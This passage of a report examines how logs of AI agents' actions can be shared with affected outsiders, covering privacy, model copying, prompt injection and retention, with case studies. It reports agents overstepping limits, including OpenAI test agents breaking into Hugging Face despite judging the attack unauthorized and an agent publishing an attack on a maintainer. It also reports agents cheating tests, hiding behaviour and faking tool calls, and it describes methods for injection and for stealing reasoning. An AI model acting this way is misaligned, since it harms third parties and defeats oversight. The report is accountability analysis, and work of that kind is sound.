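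More careful editing can protect identities much better than masking names. Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested this in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, using 53 real interviews that an earlier attack had already linked to particular people. After ordinary name removal, attackers could still identify between 26 and 40 of the interviewees, depending on the model they used. The paper's own method, which rewrites only the risky phrases, left between zero and seven identifiable and kept 72% to 76% of the information that a researcher might want. Losing about a quarter of the detail may be tolerable in interview research, but in an action log the lost detail might include the one fact that proves a mistake.

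These tests are most relevant to logs that go to many readers, such as a bulk release to researchers or to the other side in a lawsuit. An extract carries a different risk, because its reader may know the people in it. Entry 5 of the landlord's log reads, "Both pass on income. The filing rules out the first. Recommend the second." It names no one, but the applicant could walk past the building a month later, read the new tenant's name on the doorbell, and know that the tenant earns at least $4,350 a month. Tests in which strangers search the web don't measure this risk. The landlord would do better to release only the middle sentence, because it is the only one solely about the applicant.

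### What the log reveals about the principal

Logs also expose the people agents work for. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) invented 1,000 users and had an agent carry out four tasks for each, on travel, health, shopping and career learning. They then gave AI models the tool-call records, without the users' conversations or the agent's reasoning, and asked for 17 facts about each user, including citizenship, religion, name and phone number.

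| What the model saw | Correct answers | Average out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it had to guess | 17.97% | 3.1 |
| Tool names and the order of calls | 14.53% | 2.5 |
| One outside service's share of a task | 24.24% | 4.1 |
| The complete tool-call record of one task | 26.25% | 4.5 |
| One task's requests, without the results | 27.71% | 4.7 |
| Linked records of all four tasks | 32.77% | 5.6 |

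The complete record of one task revealed about one and a half extra facts. Only 35 of 16,000 attempts to infer exact identifiers from it were correct. Outside services already receive much of the revealing material when the agent calls them. In a direct comparison, seeing a whole task added about three percentage points to what one service could infer from its own share. An extract from one task would therefore usually reveal little extra about the principal, but a long run of linked records would reveal more.

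Duan and colleagues' comparisons give some idea of what redaction could achieve, though they didn't test defences directly. Cutting the record down to tool names and their order removed the advantage over guessing, but it would make the extract nearly useless to the applicant, who would learn that the agent had called a screening service but nothing about the eviction filing. Hiding the results while leaving the requests didn't help. The users and their behaviour were artificial, so real logs may reveal more or less.

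A log entry that records only "web search" is much safer to share than one that names the site, because website addresses reveal more than tool names. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) gives the example of someone who asks an agent about reproductive health. The agent may visit clinics, support forums and medical sites, and the list of sites reveals the subject even if nobody sees the pages. Elsaghbini (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprinting and Navigation Prediction in Web Browsing*, found that even short browsing sessions can identify a person.

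Personal agents collect far more than the landlord's agent did. In the Associated Press article *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, Grantham-Philips (2026) describes how Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard for him. Muse accepted an offer and gave the buyer Robb's home address, taken from his Facebook Marketplace profile. When the buyer turned up late at night, Muse told him that Robb was there. Robb did not know any of this was happening. He had given Muse permanent permission without realising how much that covered.

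Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card immediately gets all the card's past transactions, and that nobody can take back what it has already seen. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech pointed out that an agent reading an inbox also reads what friends and family wrote, without their agreement.

If the plumber had a dispute with a homeowner who used such an agent, the full trace might include a doctor's letter that the agent opened while looking for the plumber's quote. An extract could leave out the letter without weakening the plumber's case. The argument for extracts therefore gets stronger as agents gain access to more accounts, but extracts also take more work to prepare, because someone has to separate the few relevant entries from everything else the agent read.

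### Copying a model from its explanations

Companies also worry that explanations will help competitors copy their software. Suppose a lender scores applicants by multiplying each of 20 factors by a secret weight, then adding the results and a secret fixed number. Someone who sees only the scores needs 21 well-chosen cases to work out all 21 secret numbers. If the lender also explains how much each factor would change the score, one case reveals all 20 weights, and the fixed number can be worked out from that case's score.

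Smitha Milli, Ludwig Schmidt, Anca Dragan and Moritz Hardt showed in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019) that this problem extends to simple neural networks. They could copy a model with far fewer queries when they had explanations of this kind than when they had only its predictions. The short phrases in an American credit refusal contain no weights, so they reveal much less.

With language models, the concern is mostly about reasoning text. A competitor can collect a strong model's reasoning on thousands of problems and train a weaker model to imitate it, which is called distillation. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have reported attempts to copy their models, and that many commercial systems no longer show raw reasoning. Users often get a summary instead.

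Summaries of a model's reasoning can help others copy its abilities, even when the full reasoning is hidden. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to write out plausible reasoning from an answer and a short summary. They applied it to answers and summaries from GPT-5.4 mini, which hides its reasoning, and trained smaller models on the reasoning it produced. One of these scored 52.4% on a set of maths problems, compared with 16.4% when trained on the answers and summaries alone. Part of that gap may reflect harm from training without full reasoning, since training on bare answers lowered another small model's maths score from 71.2% to 61.0%. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that hiding the reasoning makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it.

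*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes publishing a model's reasoning in a rewritten form that keeps the information but is less useful for training other models. The rewriting hindered copying only slightly. A fairly large model trained on the rewritten text scored 46.88 on a maths competition, compared with 54.17 when trained on the original.

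*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a more aggressive method, which alters the sentences that matter most to the model's answer. This may be acceptable for protecting a product, but not for a log, because those are the sentences an affected person or a court would most need to read, and a provider that altered them would be falsifying evidence.

The risk of copying depends heavily on how much reasoning is disclosed. Zhang and colleagues got their training material by asking the model they were copying about 10,000 questions, while the landlord's log contains two short pieces of reasoning. A competitor would learn far more by paying for the model and asking it questions. Trade secrecy is therefore a fair reason to refuse outsiders a bulk copy of full traces, but a weak reason to refuse the applicant the one sentence about the eviction filing.

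If the landlord has only a summary of the agent's reasoning and the exact wording matters, the provider could show the original to a court expert or regulator without giving competitors anything to train on.

### Manipulating the agent

A log could also help someone attack the agent that produced it. Agents read emails, web pages and files written by strangers. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material, hoping the agent will follow them. A full trace shows the agent's own instructions, tools and sources of information, which might help an attacker plan.

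Security researchers usually don't count on keeping an agent's design secret. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) assumes that attackers know everything about the design, including the agent's instruction templates and tools. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. *TopicAttack* (2025) assumes that attackers know neither which model they are attacking nor its instructions, and still treats manipulation as a realistic threat.

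Inside knowledge helped attackers only slightly in at least one test. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) found that attacks succeeded 4.1% more often when the attacker knew the names of the user and the model, and slightly less often when the attacker guessed them wrongly. A full trace contains much more than names, so this doesn't show that publishing the instructions would be equally harmless. It does suggest that a notice naming the landlord and the model would add little risk, particularly as anyone who deals with the landlord already knows the landlord's name.

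Revealing the details of a particular task may be more dangerous than revealing the agent's general design. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* treats these details, such as the exact request and the names of files the agent will use, as a separate kind of knowledge. An attacker who had them could tailor a message to that task. Delaying the log's release should remove most of this advantage for a single task, because the task would be over before outsiders could read about it. This inference is untested, and it is weaker for an agent that does the same job every morning.

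An extract for the applicant would have to name the screening company, but it could leave out the agent's tool list, its general instructions and the other sources it consults. An auditor may need the full design to judge whether the agent is easy to manipulate, and can read it under a duty of confidentiality.

Passwords are the exception to nearly all of this. Entry 2 of the landlord's log contains the password "maple-4471", and neither a summary of the design nor a delay makes that entry safe to release. The old passwords that Pavur received still opened Knerr's accounts. The landlord should keep the password out of the log, and change it if it has ever been there.

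## What deployed agents record and who can see it

A landlord can remove passwords from an agent's log and share an extract with a rental applicant who asks for it, but only if the log exists and the applicant knows that an agent was involved. People who write publicly about agents have said much more about recording an agent's actions than about notifying outsiders or correcting mistakes.

### A complete record and no way to use it

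The audit by Shi and DiFranzo is the most direct evidence of this imbalance. It covers 63 public documents from 2020 or later, of which 46 are research papers and 17 are other sources, including technical manuals, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Shi and DiFranzo searched outwards from well-known work on agents, using academic databases and official documentation. Each document had to cover a system that does more than answer a single message, describe at least one mechanism through which the system acts, and give enough detail to rate at least two functions.

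Under the strict rating criteria, retrying a failed task didn't count as recovery, because retrying doesn't undo a mistake such as emailing the wrong person. A feedback form counted as a clear way to contest an action only if the document also described a review.

| Function | Clearly described | Partly described | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent acts through | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
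| Traces or monitoring | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| A pause before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| A check independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery from a mistaken action | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to contest an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

(Three rows add up to 62 because the function didn't apply to one document.)

Part of the gap comes from how documents were selected. Those with no mechanism for acting were excluded, so the high figure for tools was nearly guaranteed. Research papers also rarely describe a complaints process. But the 17 other sources had the same pattern, with nine clearly describing traces and none clearly describing recovery. The figure of one for contesting slightly understates coverage, since another 28 documents described it in part. The audit also measures only public documentation, not controls that companies don't disclose.

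Shi and DiFranzo argue that an operator can hold a complete technical trace of an agent's action while the person affected has no notice of it, no reference number and no way to get it corrected. Suppose two travellers share a booking and one asks the airline's agent to cancel it. The airline can reconstruct every step, but the other traveller turns up at the airport without a ticket, unaware that an agent cancelled the booking. An email with a reference number would help that traveller in a way that a better log wouldn't.

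The wider problem has been called the "reduced-supervision paradox". An agent is useful because nobody has to watch each step, but this means more depends on the permissions, pauses, records and repairs that replace watching. If a company supplies only the records, its customers and other people have to find the mistakes, often too late to stop them.

### What thirty products disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. It recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent from public sources. The companies had four weeks to correct this information, but they sent substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

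Ten of the agents gave detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning. Six summarized their reasoning without a detailed record of tool use, and 12 either offered no usage monitoring or only warned users when they reached a limit. For many business products, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

These figures describe what customers can see. The most relevant finding for outsiders is that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented default for telling users or third parties that they are AI. Business platforms generally leave that duty to the customer. Staufer and colleagues sometimes go further and say the agents don't disclose what they are, but a missing policy doesn't prove that. Without a documented policy, the neighbour who got the landlord's stray letter couldn't have looked up whether to expect a notice.

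Websites can identify agents slightly more easily than people can. Seven agents had published fixed identifiers and network addresses that let a website recognise them, while six explicitly presented themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent digitally signed each web request, which lets the website check the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes. If the landlord used ChatGPT Agent, the tenant-screening company could confirm which product had logged in. The applicant would have no similar way to check, because they receive a letter rather than a web request.

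Companies already disagree about whether agents should identify themselves. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because its browser agent, Comet, didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has defended AI assistants' right to fetch web pages, despite instructions meant for automated visitors, by comparing them to human assistants. The comparison is a weaker argument against identification, because a human assistant who phones a supplier will usually say who they work for.

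### How long Anthropic keeps agent records

A company can keep some logs much longer than others. The table lists Anthropic's default retention periods, mostly from its *API and data retention* as it stood in December 2026. Developers' software uses the API to send requests to Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Code is a coding agent, and Cowork is an agent for office work.

| How someone uses Claude | What Anthropic keeps | For how long |
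|---|---|---|
| Through the API, with most models | No prompts or replies by default | Not applicable |
| Through the API, with the most capable models | Prompts and replies | 30 days |
| Managed Agents, which Anthropic hosts | Full session transcripts | Until the customer deletes them |
| Cowork or Claude Code on a business user's computer | Session transcripts available to the employer | 6 years, unless the employer sets another period |
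| Cowork in the cloud, for a business | Session transcripts | No default period |
| Claude Code on a personal plan | Session data | 30 days, or 5 years if the user allows its use to improve the models |

The personal-plan figures come from Anthropic's Claude Code documentation of May 2026. The API default is less clear than the table suggests. In June 2026, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* described it as automatic deletion within 30 days. A business can check its contract for the terms that apply to it.

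Some business customers can arrange for "zero data retention", under which Anthropic stores no prompts or replies once it has returned an answer. However, Anthropic may keep material that its automated safety systems flag for up to two years, or longer if the law requires, and it keeps the results of its automated safety checks. Since 9 June 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic has also retained data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for most of these customers. It says this is because some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on one forbidden prompt. Certain organisations can avoid this by holding the safety data in their own storage.

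A log can exist even with zero retention at the provider. The customer's software may save everything, and Claude Code by default keeps readable transcripts on the user's machine for 30 days. But if the landlord's software vendor uses zero retention and saves nothing itself, the applicant has no log to request.

### Who can open the transcripts

An employer's compliance and security teams can retrieve the prompts, replies and tool activity of each Claude Cowork or Claude Code session together, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* adds that Cowork reports which files the agent read or changed, and whether each action was approved manually or automatically. A large letting company could therefore check whether its staff approve refusals themselves. For developers who build on Anthropic's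 API, the same system supplies administrative events but not prompts or replies, according to the company's *Compliance API FAQ*.

By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations it keeps from its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after a safety flag, and every access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Eligible business customers can also get logs of this access, which could show them who had looked at their data, somewhat as J.M. learned when colleagues had opened his file at the Finnish bank. The people whose incomes and evictions appear in the conversations don't get these logs.

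People who aren't registered users can still write to Anthropic and, depending on the country, ask what personal data it holds about them, request a copy, have the data corrected or deleted, or object to its use. Where EU or British law applies, Anthropic promises a reply within a month, with up to two more months for complex or numerous requests. But its notice to non-users mainly covers data used to train models. Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, a commercial customer that puts someone's personal data into Claude is the controller of that data, so the customer has to handle the request. The rental applicant would have to go back to the landlord or the landlord's software vendor.

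The applicant might have a better argument for going to Anthropic directly if the landlord used a personal plan, because the exclusion covers only commercial customers. But the landlord could delete the conversation at any time, and Anthropic removes deleted conversations from its storage systems within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. The GDPR gives an organisation about a month to answer an access request, so the conversation could be gone before the answer is due unless somebody preserves it.

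### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that OpenAI also offers zero retention to approved customers. When users report a problem, they can include a conversation number that lets OpenAI find the matching logs. An outsider who received a message from the agent has no such number. OpenAI is better placed than many providers to hold a full record of ChatGPT Agent's work, because it controls the model and the surrounding software and hosts the virtual computer the agent runs on.

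Google's Gemini Enterprise and Microsoft's Copilot Studio let businesses build their own agents. Staufer and colleagues note that these agents can start work when an email arrives or a database changes, with no human involved during the task. Companies that provide agent-building platforms generally can't foresee every use, and the businesses using them can't inspect the underlying model, so an outsider with a complaint may need records from both.

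How a business buys a model also affects who holds the record. Anthropic handles the data when a business uses Claude through Microsoft Foundry, Google handles it for the version of Claude that it manages on its own cloud, and Amazon handles it for Claude on Bedrock. An applicant who knows that Claude wrote a refusal letter therefore can't tell from that alone which company might have the transcript.

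How long a record survives is rather arbitrary. A job applicant turned down by a big employer's Cowork agent might find the transcript intact five years later, while one turned down by a small firm whose developer relied on the API might find no record the next day. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs will narrow this gap for hiring, but not for private lettings.

### Records that colleagues can already read

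Software developers come closest to sharing an agent's work with people who didn't instruct it. They usually keep a project's code in a shared repository, which stores every change. If one developer's agent rewrites a file, the rest of the team can see which lines it changed and comment before anyone accepts the change. In a public repository, anyone can read the changes.

A stored code change shows the outcome of an agent's work, but not necessarily the process behind it. Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence* that the change doesn't identify the model, the tools it called or any bypassed approval. A hidden instruction on a web page could have influenced the code without leaving a trace in it. The agent's session may have recorded all this, but nothing links that record to the change. The gap affects a lot of software. Kainan and Hershman quote Google's chief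 executive, Sundar Pichai, as writing in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, with engineers approving it.

Two employees of JFrog, a company that sells tools for managing software releases, propose attaching a signed record to each finished piece of work. The record would list every agent session that contributed, the models and tools used, the person responsible and any human reviewers. They describe a design and don't report on its use. The record would mainly serve a company's own internal controls, but it could apply to other kinds of work, including customer support, where it would carry the case's ticket number.

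That would work well for outsiders. The applicant could use the case number from the refusal letter to ask for the relevant entries from every session behind the decision, without access to the landlord's system.

Repositories are an easy case in other respects, because members already trust each other with the code and can often reverse a mistaken change. Shi and DiFranzo note that a colleague can comment on a change, but that public documents rarely give people outside the review any right to a reply or a remedy.

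### What an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues work backwards from an accident and ask which records would explain it. They sort causes into system factors, such as a flaw in training; contextual factors, such as a bad source or a broken tool; and cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooks, misunderstands or mishandles something. (They use "cognitive" only as a label for faulty behaviour and don't assume that agents think like people.)

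In the case of the stranger's eviction filing, if the screening report gave a different middle name and the agent ignored it, both the landlord's side and the screening company made a mistake. If the report contained no such clue, the screening company is mainly at fault. To tell which happened, an investigator needs the whole report as the agent received it, not just a log entry that says "one eviction filing".

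Ezell and colleagues separate what companies should put in an ordinary incident report from what they should keep for investigators:

| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs, including reasoning text |
| System | Exact version and non-sensitive settings | Training information and a history of changes |
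| Tools | What each tool was and what it allowed | What the agent did with it, and its state before, during and after |

Even a complete log can lack an important fact. For example, if an agent works through a browser and its log consists of screenshots, they may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy during an earlier session.

EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how the public account can differ from the full record. An attacker's email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. The public notices described what could happen but left out details explaining exactly how and why Copilot complied. Ezell and colleagues say that investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning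 text and the history of Microsoft's defences.

Hardly any of that material belongs in an extract given to an outsider, but an independent investigator who read the material could tell people whether their messages had leaked.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation requires. They would also allow longer periods for riskier work, such as financial decisions, and suggest that strictly limiting who qualifies for zero retention could reduce misuse. A short default period, like the AI Act's six-month minimum, could end before a rejected applicant suspects that anything went wrong.

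### How record-keeping changes behaviour at work

Keeping more records affects the staff who appear in them. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems (*Accountability Capture*, 2025). Of the 100, 87 said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, and 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation. Of those 58, 50 thought the changes were good. Some described colleagues becoming more careful.

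But 23 respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One had seen people "performing mass changes to information" to meet their targets, then reversing the changes after the audit. Forty-seven per cent of respondents said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. One described an "Orwellian feeling", and others mentioned colleagues becoming depressed or less active.

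This could easily happen with approvals. If a letting company disciplined staff for approving refusals in four seconds, staff might learn to wait thirty seconds before tapping the button, without reading any more of the file. The log would look better but be less reliable as evidence of review. A company that wants timings to reflect how long staff spend reviewing files should probably avoid using them to rate individual employees, although a regulator investigating discrimination may still need them.

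The survey also gives a little evidence on deployers who would rather not keep records that could be used against them. Sixteen per cent of respondents said their organisation had to record information it would prefer not to. Chappidi and colleagues didn't ask whether the reason was fear of outsiders' claims, so the figure can't show how common that motive is. The survey wasn't specifically about AI agents, and most of its participants, who were recruited online, had five years' experience or less.

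It reports that organisations recorded information about users in 41% of responses, but about other people affected by the system's results in only 9%. Respondents may have overlooked some people whose names appear in the logs, so the second figure could be too low. Even so, many outsiders who ask for their part of a record might find that nobody had organised the records for such requests.

### What a log can prove

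A log that nobody has falsified is strong evidence of events that software recorded as they happened, but much weaker evidence of why they happened. Some entries in the landlord's log are much stronger evidence than others.

| Entry | What it is good evidence of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Screening report | The agent received a report linking the applicant to an eviction filing | Whose eviction it was |
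| 5. Reasoning text | The filing probably mattered | Whether the result would have been different without it |
| 6. Approval | Someone tapped "approve" after four seconds | What they read or understood |
| 7. Letter to the neighbour | The agent sent the letter to the wrong address | Whether the neighbour read it |

Entry 5 is the easiest to read too much into, because it looks like a confession. Reasoning text can be revealing. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose reasoning showed that it planned to cheat in a test by skipping some of the checks on its code. But they warn that such text doesn't always match the process that produced the action. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

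Training can make the reasoning text less reliable too. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour. A damaging sentence in the text is therefore good reason to investigate, but a reassuring one proves little. If entry 5 had read "Both applicants assessed fairly on income", that would not have been evidence that the eviction filing played no part.

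Even a record of actions needs checking if it comes only from the model's own output. An independent review of a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, cited by Kainan and Hershman, found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Records from the outside service are a useful check. For example, the screening company's server would show whether the landlord's agent actually requested two reports at 09:03.

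As with a refused loan, an investigator could rerun the case without the filing to see whether the result changes. The rerun needs the original instructions and data, the same version of the model, and the same settings, such as the one that controls how much its answers vary. The landlord may have kept the reports, but only the provider can supply the old model. If an applicant complains a year later, it may be impossible to repeat the decision even with a complete log.

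## Four incidents in which outsiders sought an agent's records

In four incidents between December 2025 and September 2026, people not involved in running an agent tried to find out why it had done something to them or to others. The operator in the first incident had already put its agents' logs on a public website, and the operator in the second never gave a name. The other two incidents involved OpenAI. In one, it let three outside researchers read some of its agents' records. In the other, it confirmed that the agents were its own only after outsiders had published the evidence.

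### A thank-you email to Rob Pike

On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go, received an email thanking him for more than four decades of work on computing. An AI agent had written and sent the email, and nobody had asked the agent to contact Pike in particular. Pike posted a furious response on the social network Bluesky.

The signature of the email Pike received gave the model's name, Claude Opus 4.5, and the name and web address of its project, AI Village. A notice at the bottom said that the sender was an AI system and that its conversations go online by default. AI Village is an experiment by a non-profit called Sage, which had been running a group of AI agents for hours a day since April. Each agent has an email account, and anyone can replay what the agents did.

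Pike didn't ask for the log, but a software developer who writes about AI went looking for it. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, describes how he did it. He couldn't easily find the email in the replay, so he saved the data behind the web page and had a coding agent search it for Pike's name. By 26 December he had published this sequence, with times in UTC:

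- 18:37: The agent has found Pike's address in the public record of a code change and typed it into a new email.
- 18:39: It has added the subject line.
- 18:42: It has typed six paragraphs of thanks.
- 18:43: It has sent the email and checked that the number of sent messages rose from 58 to 59.

AI Village had given its agents the goal "Do random acts of kindness" for the day. This agent had already thanked Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, who designed other programming languages, and was choosing a fourth recipient. No person reviewed the emails before they went out. Anthropic had no part in the experiment, though some people had blamed it because its model's name was in the signature.

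Adam Binksmith, who co-created AI Village, replied to Willison that the project had now told its agents not to send unsolicited emails. Public logs alone hadn't brought about that change. In November, AI Village had itself reported that its Claude agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, and that most contained errors or fabrications. Many never reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. Binksmith conceded that the project should probably have changed the instructions sooner. The new factor in December was a famous recipient whose anger other programmers were discussing.

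Publishing an agent's full log also exposes the people it writes to. Willison removed Pike's email address before quoting the entries, but anyone looking up the email to Pike would also learn who else had received one. That matters little for a thank-you note, but if the landlord's agent published its log in the same way, anyone could read both rental applicants' incomes.

### An attack from an unknown operator

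Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an agent called "MJ Rathbun", citing a rule that contributions must come from people. The agent researched him and published a blog post accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* records that Shambaugh disputed some of the post's claims and thought the post could damage his reputation or mislead other agents.

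Shambaugh could see the agent's public actions, including its code, its comments and a later apology, but not its instructions or whether a person had asked for the attack. He also didn't know who ran the agent, so he had nobody to send a request to, and even a broad right to inspect the log wouldn't have helped him at that point.

The operator came forward anonymously after six days. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's account of what he then learned. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment", claimed to have given it very little guidance, and denied having read the post before it appeared. The operator also released the file that set the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but no instruction to attack anyone.

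This was in effect an extract that the deployer had chosen, and Shambaugh had little to check it against. The agent had posted its own copy of the personality file, which matched except that the last several lines were missing. For the rest he had to rely on indirect clues. The agent's code request, attack and apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and its long posts followed each other too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. He even compared apostrophes, which were curly in the operator's statement and straight in the agent's posts. He ended up with these odds:

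| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without direction | 75% |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% |
| A person wrote it and pretended to be an agent | 5% |

Two parts of the full trace could have narrowed this down considerably. The operator's messages during those 59 hours would have shown whether anyone ordered the attack. A history of changes to the personality file would have shown who wrote its more combative lines. Their authorship is uncertain because the file included an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" had appeared. The operator's denial is also unclear, because one part of it reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing.

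No single model provider could have filled the gap. According to the operator, the agent switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything it did. Someone trying to reconstruct the events from the providers' records would have had to identify every provider and contact each one before it deleted its records.

Shambaugh argues that the exact explanation matters little to everyone else, because personalised harassment is now easy to produce either way. He is right about the general danger, but the explanation affects how much blame the operator deserves, since ordering a defamatory post is worse than failing to supervise software. If Baum and colleagues are right that people must answer for an agent's conduct even when they aren't at fault, the operator owed Shambaugh an answer in both cases.

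Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and asked GitHub, the website where the agent had submitted its code, to keep the account as a public record. The agent became inactive there. He had found clues to the operator's location and background but didn't publish them, because he thought a witch hunt would do no good. An agent identifier tied to a responsible person would have given him somewhere to send his questions on the first day.

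Press coverage was not a reliable substitute for the agent's records. The technology site Ars Technica retracted an article about the incident after reportedly presenting AI-generated text as quotations from Shambaugh.

### Seventeen thousand events at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 it discovered that AI agents had broken into part of its systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company had a log of the attacker's actions with more than 17,000 recorded events. The company could use this log to reconstruct a timeline, list the credentials that the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys, but it couldn't tell which model was behind the attack or who was running it.

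Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. An affected party with less expertise could easily get a complete log and not understand it.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing their cybersecurity skills, and for several days OpenAI didn't know that they were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, give these dates:

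| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 July | The agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An internal alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that it was responsible |
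| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical report |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish theirs |

So on 17 July, OpenAI was asking Hugging Face for information even though OpenAI had the fullest record of the attack. A right of access wouldn't have helped Hugging Face that day, because it didn't know whom to ask and OpenAI didn't know it had anything to disclose. Outsiders can get information from a log only if the deployer monitors its agents well enough to recognise what they have done.

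After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked it to release the agents' traces and provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request by 27 July. Ticong points out that a company in Hugging Face's position sees only what happened on its own systems, so it may have to replace credentials or rebuild servers before it knows whether it needs to. She also accepts that a public release would have to leave out passwords and details of exploitable flaws, which researchers wouldn't need in order to study the agents' behaviour.

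Others wanted the record for different reasons. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who wanted far more detail so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, a co-founder who has since left OpenAI, asked for a detailed transcript to find out whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking and how it had justified its behaviour. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report when it finished its review.

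The report that OpenAI published on 26 August contains hardly any of the traces. Forlini describes it as 37 pages, almost all prose, with a timeline at the end and less technical evidence than Hugging Face's own report. The OpenAI report also omits the prompt that OpenAI's researchers gave the agents. OpenAI's shorter article about the incident does quote some of the agents' messages and reasoning. In one passage, an agent calls the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized", then adds that it still has its goal to consider. Hugging Face's 17,000 events could not have shown that reasoning, but OpenAI chose which passages to quote. OpenAI was also helping Hugging Face and taking part in a forensic investigation, so Hugging Face may have seen more than the public did.

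### The terms for METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI gave much fuller records to three outside investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their published report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), sets out their terms.

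| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits |
| Dates covered | 26 June to 13 July, set by OpenAI, with nearly all the data from 7 July onwards |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, including the agents' raw reasoning |
| Other records | About 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had created |
| Staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
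| Systems | No direct access, though the investigators could ask for more data |
| Main model involved | No chance to question it or run it |
| Money | No payment, but free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000 |
| Publication | Freedom to describe the general terms, while OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |

The two sides agreed on seven questions: the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the design of the test had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last one. The investigation did not cover the extent of the security breach or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. The extent of the breach was presumably one of Hugging Face's main questions, so even if the investigation was useful to the public, it left that question to others.

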